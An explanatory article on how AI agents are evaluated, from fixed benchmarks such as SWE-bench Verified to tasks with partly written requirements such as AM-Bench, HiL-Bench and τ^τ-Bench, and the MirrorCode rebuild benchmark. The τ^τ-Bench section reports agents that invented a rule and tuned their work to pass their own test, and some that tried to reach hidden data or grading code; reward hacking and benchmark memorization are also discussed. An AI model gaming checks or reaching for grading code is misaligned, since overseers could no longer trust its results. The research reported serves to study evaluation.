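# Evaluation tasks between fixed benchmarks and open-ended goals for AI agents

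## What lies between a fixed benchmark and an open-ended goal

An AI agent is an AI model, today nearly always a large language model, that uses tools (a command line, a web browser, a set of files) over many steps to pursue a goal. Developers, customers and governments want to know what agents can do, and they usually find out by setting tasks and judging the results. These tests range from fixed benchmarks to open-ended goals. A fixed benchmark is a set of fully specified tasks that an agent works through in a closed environment and a program grades. An open-ended goal, such as running a shop at a profit or raising money for charity, has no agreed end state. A growing number of tests fall between the two. They specify a result, and the agent has to find out much of what would make it a good one, but someone can still judge at the end whether the agent delivered it.

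### One piece of work in three forms

The owner of a small firm with poor customer support could give an AI agent tasks of different scope. A narrow task is to fix a refund page that crashes when a customer leaves the order number blank, changing the code until six given tests pass. A broader one is to build a working support system using three years of support tickets, the product manual and the refund policy. The broadest is to take over the whole business and make it succeed.

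Any evaluation task has four parts: the agent's instructions, the environment it acts in, the point at which it stops, and the judge. The three versions differ in how many of these the owner decides before the agent starts.

| | Fix the bug | Build the support system | Make the business succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The fault and the behaviour the repair must produce | The result wanted, plus records from which to work out the firm's rules | An aim |
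| Setting | A copy of the code on an isolated machine | A copy of the records and software, perhaps with staff to question | The market, with real customers and money |
| Stopping point | Submission, or the end of the budget | Handover of a system, or a deadline | None that everyone would accept |
| Judge | A program that runs the tests | An expert, the staff, or a program that replays tickets the agent never saw | Owner, customers and accountant, who may disagree |

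The goals in the last column can be hard to evaluate even when the result is a number, such as profit. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the company Andon Labs gave an agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Profit in the third month might be high because the agent sold off stock, or low because few people walked past. It is also hard to decide when to stop. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, at a cost of about $20,000. In a 2026 podcast from the research group Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said his impression was that Carlini ended the run mostly on a gut feeling that progress had stalled.

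In all three versions, "the agent" consists of a model and a scaffold (some developers say harness). The model produces the text and makes the decisions. The scaffold is the software that passes inputs to the model, carries out its tool calls and keeps it running in a loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together, so a score always depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

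### What the makers of a fixed benchmark decide in advance

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding agents, shows how thoroughly a benchmark's makers can settle the four parts. Each problem starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix, but does not see the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and must still pass afterward. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

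Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page documents one way of running it. The prompt gives the issue, the repository, the tools and the budget, and forbids changes to the tests. The agent works in a bare Linux container with no network. Epoch has deleted the project's later history from the container because it contains the human solution. Epoch cuts the agent off on the first turn after it has used 2 million fresh tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) or 20 million cached ones. The surrounding software still affects scores. When Epoch overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

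The first advantage of a fixed benchmark is repeatability. METR's *Desiderata*, early guidance for task writers from a Berkeley group that measures AI capabilities, recommends that tasks behave the same way on every run and use local copies of online services in case a website changes or shuts down. A checklist from the UIUC Kang Lab similarly advises evaluators to clear all leftover data between runs and avoid live websites. The second advantage is low cost, since a program can grade thousands of attempts for almost nothing. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says, for example, that evaluators can test an interesting model from an upstart company straight away.

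Comparison between models follows from the other two and may be the largest benefit. Kapoor and colleagues criticize benchmarks, but they cite the statistician David Donoho's view that shared targets were the "secret sauce" of fifty years of progress in machine learning.

These gains depend on strict rules about what counts as a proper task. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls a task valid only if a program can check success and the reference end state follows from the instructions. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and that "everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description". It gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one folder, a competent agent can fail by saving it elsewhere.

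These rules seem right for a fixed benchmark, but they exclude most of the support-system job, where much of the work is finding out what the firm wants. For example, METR's guidance lists "create a video game that humans can play" as a problem task because a person would have to score it, and suggests replacing it with a payment system that passes automated tests. The replacement is still a programming job, but it doesn't require any judgement about what players enjoy.

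### How scores mislead in both directions

Whether that kind of substitution matters is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes this concept and two ways of checking for it from measurement science. Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole ability, rather than only the part that is easy to measure. Criterion validity is how well scores correlate with something outside the test, such as the agent's performance in actual use. A hundred bug fixes in support software would have poor content validity as a test of running customer support, however hard the bugs were. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) makes the same criticism of professional certification exams, on which a model may show skill at taking tests but little professional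 competence.

A benchmark with poor validity can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate ability partly because developers can train models for them. A benchmark needs a precise specification and an automatic check, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. Any task precise enough to benchmark is therefore precise enough to train for, and developers can train on similar tasks even when they never use the test items. Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. Test items also leak into training data, directly or as close paraphrases. Finally, a closed environment leaves out the unexpected situations and vague requests that an agent would meet at work.

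How much this inflates scores depends on how far training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, and people who build benchmarks disagree about that. Burnham thinks the main problem is how people interpret the results. A high score is good evidence about tasks that resemble those in the test, and coding agents have turned out to be useful somewhat beyond that. Adamczewski, however, suspects that something about long real-world tasks is hard to capture in a benchmark. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would correctly answer half the questions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than followed. The scores are consistent with both views, so deciding between them requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

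Scores can also be too low. An agent that could do the job may run into a CAPTCHA (the puzzle a website uses to keep out bots), a limit on the number of requests, or a button that its tools cannot press. A person can clear such irrelevant obstacles in a single run, but doing so across a whole test suite is impractical. Graders can also be too rigid. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in the benchmark τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result than the expected answer. Budgets also limit what a large suite can include. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the $20,000 compiler alongside their own experiment, in which an agent published a simple iPhone app for about $1,000. Runs like these are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so the makers of large suites keep each task small and cheap.

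The argument that a failed run underestimates an agent assumes that the evaluator wants to know the best the agent can achieve under favourable conditions. Kapoor and colleagues do, because a feat that is costly today may be common soon. But a firm that plans to leave an agent running unattended cares about typical performance, which includes handling CAPTCHAs. A run that fails at a CAPTCHA therefore understates the agent's best performance but measures its typical performance fairly well.

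SWE-bench Verified ended up with both errors, although OpenAI had tried hard to avoid them when creating it in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

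The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required a specific implementation detail. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three because they come from a change that fixed all three.

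The auditors picked problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. If those are as close to impossible as OpenAI judged, an agent would struggle to score much above 84% without luck or prior exposure.

Prior exposure to the problems was common, however. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the task. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of these, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter, `edit_only`, that the hidden tests require but that is not clearly specified in the issue, and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

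Faulty tests were therefore lowering scores while memorization raised them, and the two effects could not be separated in a score near 80%. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

### A gradient with no hard boundary

OpenAI's immediate recommendation was another fixed benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which showed less contamination. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to add a different kind of test, and to explain where it belongs they arranged existing evaluations along a gradient of five levels:

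1. Single questions and answers, as in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. These are cheap and broad, but people seldom put multiple-choice questions to a model in ordinary use.
2. Open-ended chat, as in WildBench, which uses requests from real users. The exchanges are richer but still short.
3. Agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, such as SWE-bench or WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. The grader checks whether the agent finished and ignores how.
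4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis, such as METR's work on time horizons (the length of task a model can manage). Here evaluators also read the record of the agent's steps, where they can find errors and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. The tasks are still predefined and the environment closed.
5. Open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and analysts study closely what it did.

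They place a given test along five dimensions. The first is openness, or whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms. The second is complexity and duration, or whether the task would take a person days or weeks and involve many interdependent steps. The third is the number of tasks, which can range from a few that are inspected closely to a large suite. The fourth is human intervention, or whether people may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The fifth is the method of evaluation, which may rely on a detailed reading of logs or on one aggregate figure.

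No single dimension decides whether an evaluation is open-world, and the paper draws no hard line. Carlini's compiler counts as an open-world evaluation although the agents worked in a sandbox, because it was one very long task that people judged qualitatively. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, can fit either category depending on the grader. It resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work. Many people quote a version called GDPval-AA, in which a language model grades the same tasks, and that version works much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

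The support system from the opening example also has features of both. Building it might take a person two weeks, which puts it nearer the open-world end, but the agent would probably work on a copy of the firm's records, which is closer to a benchmark. The test would look like a benchmark if the evaluator replayed 500 old tickets and counted correct answers, but not if a support manager spent a day with the system and the agent's logs.

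### The intermediate task

Tests between fixed benchmarks and open-ended goals are defined by how much of what is wanted appears in the instructions, which none of the five dimensions directly records. The literature has no settled name for these tests; "intermediate task" is a plain description. An intermediate task has partial documentation, so the agent must infer, look up or ask about some requirements. Its objective is also broad, in that the instructions specify the result but omit the steps and some of the criteria. Unlike with an open-ended goal, a judge still has a reference or standard to compare the result against.

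Existing tests have the two marks to different degrees. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, the agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, which it can run without limit. If the documentation has gaps, the agent can fill them by running the copy, and every input has one right output. Adamczewski, who leads the project, describes these tasks as very precisely specified, so MirrorCode belongs near the fixed end.

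Partial documentation resembles the defect that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. A gap in the documentation is fair only if the agent has some way to discover the missing requirement and the grader accepts any result that meets it. In the SWE-bench Verified example, nobody could have deduced the name `get_annotation` from the issue, and the tests accepted nothing else. Suppose instead that the firm's refund policy fails to mention that staff always waive the deadline for faulty goods. An agent that reads three years of tickets can see the pattern, and a judge can accept any system that follows it. Spelling out the rule would make the task tidier, but the task would no longer test whether the agent could find it. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, describes a similar trade-off in test design, where tasks that experts design specify requirements most precisely,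 while tasks that start from a professional's actual workspace reproduce most of a real assignment.

Writers on the subject use four other words, often loosely, and each picks out a different feature.

- "Messy" describes the conditions of work: unclear feedback, interruptions, an environment that changes while the agent acts. Repairing a server while colleagues keep altering it is messy, though anyone can see whether the server is running afterwards.
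- "Fuzzy" describes difficulty of evaluation, because the goal is unclear or its achievement is hard to check. Writing a moving eulogy from complete notes is fuzzy without being messy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes both features in ordinary workplaces, where tasks are tangled up with other tasks and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did one well.
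- "Underspecified" describes the instructions alone. The Terminal-Bench script with no stated folder is underspecified and otherwise simple.
- "Open-world", in Kapoor and colleagues' usage, describes the evaluation as a whole, including the setting, the number of tasks and the way people study the result.

An intermediate task is deliberately underspecified and often messy. If it is so fuzzy that nobody can judge the result, it becomes an open-ended goal.

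Interest in such tasks grew as fixed benchmarks became too easy for the best models. Six weeks after OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". An evaluation is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic was using those evaluations to decide whether the model posed catastrophic risks, so it had to fall back on performance trends, which it called highly noisy and backward-looking, and on staff reports about the model's strengths and weaknesses, which it called inherently subjective. It still concluded that the model could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

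That is an uncomfortable basis for a safety decision, so tests that last longer than a benchmark but are easier to judge than an impression are appealing. OpenAI pointed to GDPval as a model for future work. Experts write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each response as a whole. OpenAI described this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Burnham expects benchmarking to move into messy real-world settings, with tests that look more like case studies. He accepts that evaluators could then no longer try a new model as soon as it comes out.

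## Tasks whose requirements are only partly written down

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether an agent building the support system would discover the unwritten rule that staff waive the refund deadline for faulty goods. The evaluator can either write a complete specification and then delete the rule, or put the rule where a real firm would have left it: in forty old tickets, in a manager's email, or in the memory of someone in the returns department.

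Deleting requirements takes far less work than scattering them. It also gives a cleaner comparison, because the same agent can attempt the complete version too, and the difference in scores measures the effect of the missing requirements. Scattering is closer to an actual job, in which the agent has to read a lot of irrelevant material, decide which of two records is current, and notice when it needs to ask someone.

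When a task leaves out a requirement, the agent must have a way to recover it. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, defines a hidden requirement as recoverable if the request omits it but the agent can still infer it or draw it out, using earlier sessions, files or a targeted question. The requirement must also be one that a competent agent would not simply guess, since otherwise the task doesn't test whether the agent can recover it.

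### Deleting facts from a complete specification

The most extreme form of deletion removes a fact and gives the agent no way to recover it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this to 48 tasks adapted from Terminal-Bench and from Harness-Bench, a benchmark that compares models and scaffolds on shared jobs. Each task has a full version and six underspecified variants, for a total of 336 test items. Each variant withholds part of the goal (what the agent must deliver), the context (which files, sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do or open). For each of these three kinds of information, one variant makes the information ambiguous and another leaves it out.

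One task, for example, is to count the lines in a text file and submit the number. The variant with an ambiguous goal calls for "a suitable summary" of the file. The variant with a missing goal gives the file's location and lists some things the agent must not touch, but includes no instruction about what to do with the file.

A program grades each run on completion and compliance. A run is complete if the agent produced the required output and took the required steps, and compliant if the agent broke none of the task's restrictions. A run must meet both criteria to succeed. The program always grades against the full specification, including requirements that the agent never saw. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four scaffolds, three times per item, for 20,160 runs in total.

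| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success (both) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a clear goal mostly failed to finish but rarely broke a rule. Agents without clear context also finished much less often, and they used more tokens, averaging about 181,000 when the context was ambiguous, against 107,000 for the full version of the task. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible sources. When constraints were blurred or left out, agents finished about as often as they did with the full version, but they frequently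 broke those constraints.

The 0% compliance in the last row is almost a consequence of the task design, so it is little evidence of how careful the agents were. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials. The missing-constraints variant drops both warnings and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. An agent that follows this instruction and opens the packet fails on compliance. The 46.6% compliance under ambiguous constraints is more informative because the request still forbids retrieving clearly secret material, although the tool descriptions make the packet look like a normal part of submitting the work.

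Many of these variants are unfair tests of skill by the standard of recoverability. For example, nobody could deduce from a file's location that its owner wanted a line count. Huang and colleagues made the deleted information unrecoverable on purpose. Their instructions for writing variants require a check that no tool description or error message contains it, and an agent that asks a question gets no reply. They wanted to measure what agents do when information is absent. The fall from 76.5% is meaningful for that purpose, since a user who sends such a request does not get the work they wanted.

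The design makes it harder to say which model handles missing requirements best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the full tasks, by a small margin, and the lowest of the five models across the underspecified ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best on those, at 24.8% compared with 17.0% for Sol. But if the agent cannot recover a missing fact, some successes will be lucky guesses, which should not repeat reliably. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9% of cases and all three times in 11.0%, while Sol succeeded all three times in 10.3%. Most of DeepSeek's lead disappears when all three attempts must succeed, which is consistent with guessing.

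The sensible response to many of these requests is to ask for the missing information. Agents did so in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, 15.6% of those with missing context and 4.9% of those with missing constraints. This order is unsurprising, because a missing goal is obvious from the request, while nothing in the request indicates a missing prohibition. With the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs in the NullClaw scaffold, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three scaffolds.

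Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the same model and scaffold's average result on the full version of the task. This raises the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints are missing, because so few agents asked. Even these estimates are generous, because they assume that the reply would have restored everything and ignore any rule that the agent broke before asking.

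### Giving the agent someone to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent recover deleted facts from someone who knows them. Its 300 tasks are altered versions of 150 code repairs from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database questions from the BIRD benchmark. Each task contains three to five blockers, which are gaps the agent cannot work around by itself. A blocker may be a missing value, a request with several plausible readings, or a pair of conflicting instructions. For instance, one database question requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

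The agent can send a question to a tool called `ask_human`. A language model compares the question with a list of the blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool is a crude imitation of a colleague. In validation the model recognized 91% of the questions that human annotators considered relevant, so an agent will occasionally ask a relevant question and not get the answer. But the stored answers are the same for every agent, and the tool can't invent requirements.

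A valid blocker must have one exact answer that appears nowhere in the agent's files and that the agent could not guess. This rules out values that an experienced developer would try anyway, such as three retries or port 8080. Trinh and colleagues then ran two checks on every task, which together test recoverability quite directly. Without the tool, reference models had to pass no more than 5% of the time, which shows that guessing rarely works. With all the answers supplied at the start, at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time, which shows that the task is feasible.

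Most of the blockers become apparent only during the work, so an agent can't do well by sending a list of questions at the start. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the question tool.

The benchmark also gives asking a score of its own, called Ask-F1. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall, R, is the share of the blockers that its questions resolve. The score is their harmonic mean:

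Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that never asks also scores badly, because its recall is zero.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the code repairs, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, and its success rate on those tasks fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. GPT-5.5 leads the fuller leaderboard, which adds some newer models, with 29% across both kinds of task and an Ask-F1 of 53%.

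Trinh and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor judgement about when to ask. That is probably right, but the pass rates make this judgement look worse than it is, so Ask-F1 is a better measure of it. An agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it catches each of four blockers 60% of the time, independently, it catches all four in only about 13% of attempts.

The skill also seems trainable. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model with a small reward for each useful question, a smaller penalty for each useless one, and another reward for the share of blockers it covered. Its questions and pass rate both improved, and training on database tasks alone also improved its results on code somewhat. This is good for users, but Kapoor and colleagues' warning about benchmarks applies here too, because a developer can train for Ask-F1 as directly as for a set of unit tests.

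An assistant that has worked with someone for weeks should be able to meet some unstated requirements without asking, such as how that person likes files named. *π-Bench* covers this case with 100 tasks for five simulated users, each of whom works with the agent over 20 sessions. The agent gets equal credit for meeting a hidden requirement unprompted and for asking a focused question about it, but none if the user has to volunteer the information. The benchmark scores the finished work separately.

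The two marks can differ widely. When DeepSeek V3.2 worked for the simulated researcher, it scored 66.9% for the finished work but 29.0% for initiative. The simulated user eventually supplies anything the agent has missed, so a passive agent can still produce a decent result, but it takes up more of the user's time. A test that marked only the result would not measure that extra time.

Getting answers to its questions doesn't guarantee that an agent will do good work either. For *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed specifications of 480 real open-source projects, averaging 6,764 tokens, and cut each one down to a short product request, averaging 276 tokens. The agent must build the software from the request, but can ask a simulated product owner up to 16 questions. The product owner can reply only from stored records. Black-box tests then check how the software behaves,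 regardless of its internal design.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases after drawing out 69.6% of the hidden constraints. GPT-5.5 drew out more constraints, 73.7%, but passed slightly fewer cases, 37.2%. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues removed the need to ask by adding every stored answer to the request. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original specification, which contained the same facts but not as fragments. Working from fragments is much harder when they are spread over hundreds of files.

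### Scattering facts through a firm's records

*τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) sets a task very similar to the support-system task. An AI agent, here called the builder, must produce a working customer-service agent for an airline, a retailer, a telecom company or a bank. Shi and colleagues describe the benchmark as a counterpart to ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a working copy. In *τ^τ-Bench*, the builder starts from whatever records the business has kept.

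Shi and colleagues split complete customer-service policies from an earlier family of benchmarks into atomic facts, which are statements that can be checked one at a time. For example, one of the bank's facts is that the fee for using another bank's cash machine with an Evergreen account is at most $2.50 per withdrawal. The airline has 85 facts, the retailer 119, the telecom company 155 and the bank 2,969. Because the airline and retail policies were already public, Shi and colleagues changed every value in them so that a builder could not rely on memory.

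Language models then wrote documents where a firm might have left these facts, including support transcripts, spreadsheets, email threads, screenshots and recordings of meetings. The Evergreen cap appears in an email thread about an approaching filing deadline. The thread mentions an uncapped 1.5% fee from an earlier workshop, and a trainer asks what happens when a machine runs out of cash partway through a withdrawal. A manager finally sets the fee at 1% of the cash dispensed, up to $2.50. A builder that searches for "Evergreen" and reads only the first match could easily get the wrong fee.

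Many of the documents contain no policy facts. In the bank's section on cash-machine fees, all 145 facts are spread across 26 of the 86 documents. The writing instructions require the largest document of each type to contain no policy facts, so that a builder can't pick out the useful files by size.

A program checks that each fact appears in the document that should contain it, so that the facts can be recovered. An audit also removes any amount, date or policy claim that is not supported by the facts or the firm's database. The audit is needed because a language model writing a realistic email will readily invent a plausible rule, and a builder that read the email carefully and followed that rule would lose marks.

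In 20 of the 53 tasks, the builder can learn some requirements only by asking a simulated client, which GPT-5.5 plays as a busy operations manager. One retail task has 19 such requirements, of which 13 appear in no document and six are described differently in different documents. The client answers plainly if the builder raises one of these subjects, but volunteers nothing. If the builder asks for a list of the rules, the client says to look in the records. Because the client's knowledge is a fixed list, Shi and colleagues can count the requirements each builder failed to ask about.

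The builder has eight hours and no internet access. It must connect its service agent to the firm's software and choose a model to run the agent on, usually from about 20 options. In ten tasks, the software contains planted faults. The average cost of a conversation must stay under a limit. The builder can write and run test scenarios, but it never sees the real ones.

After submission, simulated customers ask the service agent for help with tasks such as cancelling a flight or disputing a fee. A conversation passes if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the right information, regardless of how the agent is designed.

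The score for a task is the average reward over these conversations minus a penalty for overspending:

S = max(0, mean reward − p)

p = max(0, mean spend / budget − 1)

In its own tests, one builder repeatedly measured quality of 0.49 at 3.0 times the budget, but it submitted the agent anyway. The penalty of 2.0 (3.0 − 1) exceeded the quality, so the agent scored zero. The same quality would have earned a positive score only if the agent had used less than 1.49 times the budget. In all, 21 builds overspent, and the penalty reduced ten of them from a positive score to zero. Underspending was more common. Service agents built by Claude Opus 5 used 58% of their budget on average, which suggests that many of them could have run on a stronger model.

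### What the builders got wrong

The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, scored 23.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 22.0%. An expert-written reference scored 82.2%, but an average human developer would not achieve this. The expert helped make the benchmark and worked with a model, starting from the facts that the builders had to recover. The score also uses the strongest version measured for each kind of task. The reference shows that good service agents are possible within the budgets. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the scattered information, because the builder was different too. AM-Bench measures that effect much better because it has matched full versions.

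The overall figure also depends heavily on banking, which accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 72.8% in retail, 55.9% in airline and 48.2% in telecom, but 5.9% in banking. If the four domains had equal weight, its average would be about 46%. A single banking task can involve up to 580 facts, several times the number in any other domain.

Much of the trouble in banking arises because the builders search by keyword and read few of the files. On the tasks that cover the whole bank, they ran 22 to 53 keyword searches over roughly 1,700 files, and each builder opened fewer than 80 files. One resulting agent told a customer who wanted a credit card that it had no verified list of the bank's cards. Keyword search works well in code, where a function's name leads to the places that use it, but badly in correspondence, where the sentence that settles a rule may not contain the word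 the builder searched for.

The builders also rarely asked the client questions, and conversations with the client made up only 0.3% of their tool calls. On tasks with a client, builds in which the builder asked nothing averaged about 0.16, and those with four or more questions averaged 0.50. The kind of task may explain part of this correlation. Twelve of the 20 tasks with a client are in banking, where scores were low anyway, so if builders asked less there, the domain would account for some of the gap.

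Individual cases are more convincing. One builder searched three times for a memo that the records cited, decided that the gap was "inherent to the task", and submitted. The client would have supplied the missing figure, $2,500, if asked. In another set of tasks, the firm's software sometimes completed a booking and then reported a timeout. Builders that told the client about this learned the intended way to recover, and their agents handled such bookings correctly. One builder that didn't tell the client produced an agent that told a customer the booking had failed when it had gone through.

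The builders' own tests made their agents look better than they were. In the retail task, where the client held 19 requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 18 minutes and asked about two of them. When one of its tests then failed, it discovered that the firm's software was returning a field under the wrong name and fixed the problem. Its final agent passed all ten scenarios it had written but scored 59.7% with the hidden customers, against 85.8% for the reference. The builder had based both the scenarios and the agent on the same reading of the records, so the scenarios could reveal coding mistakes but not rules it had never found. Another builder couldn't find a document that the records mentioned, so it made up a rule the document might have contained, wrote a test for that rule, and adjusted its agent until the test passed. Some builders also tried to access hidden data or the grading code,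 but failed.

Missing information doesn't explain all the lost marks. About 92% of the service agents had the same basic design, in which one model works in a loop with a set of tools. In a separate telecom experiment, Shi and colleagues gave the builder a one-line hint to sort customers' requests by type and review tool calls before making them, and its score rose from 31% to 67%. The hint contained nothing about the firm's policies, so a low score on this benchmark may reflect weak design as much as weak investigation.

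Real requirements can be undocumented or contradict each other, and Shi and colleagues say they do not measure whether an agent notices this. Every policy fact in their benchmark is in at least one document or known to the client, and the facts are all consistent, which is what makes the work gradable. The tasks with a client test a limited form of this skill, because the builder has to realize that the records leave something out, but the client always knows the answer. The owner of a real firm may never have decided whether the waiver for faulty goods covers something a customer bought second-hand. An agent that searched every ticket and questioned every member of staff would find no rule, and should then tell the owner that the firm needs one.

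## Broad objectives with a measurable result

If a firm's owner has never decided whether a refund rule covers second-hand goods, nobody can say whether an agent applied the rule correctly. The problem disappears if the firm already has a program that handles refunds and the owner wants a new one that behaves the same way. "Rebuild this program" is still a broad objective, because it doesn't specify the program's rules or how to organize the new code. But the agent can answer any question about what the new program should do by running the old one.

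A broad objective can be measured by a single number. For example, the task "Make this model's error rate as low as you can" leaves the method to the agent, but anyone can tell which of two results is better by comparing their error rates.

A low score is easier to interpret with either kind of objective than on *τ^τ-Bench*, where it may reflect missed rules as well as weak design. When nobody disputes the goal, a low score more likely means that the agent planned the work badly, made mistakes carrying it out, or stopped too early.

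### Rebuilding a program without its source code

The 25 programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* range from small Unix utilities to language interpreters. For each program, Epoch AI gives the agent the documentation, a working copy that it can run but not read, and a set of example tests. The agent can score its work on these tests any number of times without ending the run. It has no internet access.

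The agent's version of a program passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the agent never sees 34% of them. If it could see them all, it could store the expected outputs in a table instead of writing a program that computes them. An agent might also cheat by having its version call the original, so Epoch runs the tests in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. Epoch also tried instructing agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

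In the headline result, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one for a niche command that edits date annotations. Epoch AI reasonably calls this result near-perfect, but it counts as a failure under the all-or-nothing rule.

According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 led at the June 2026 launch with 56% of tasks solved, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%. The leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any large ones. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

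Epoch's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs. It covers 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the 56% score, which also counted the programs that every model could rebuild.

These budgets are far larger than usual. Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks. A MirrorCode run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human intervention. The run is good evidence that an agent can keep working that long, but it probably didn't produce a complete program, because no model had solved a large task at launch.

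The human times are much less certain than the agents' times. Epoch estimates, but has not measured, that an engineer without AI would take 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so Claude Opus 4.7 was between 6 and 49 times as fast. The estimate supports the claim that the agent did weeks of human work, but is too wide to support a precise number of weeks.

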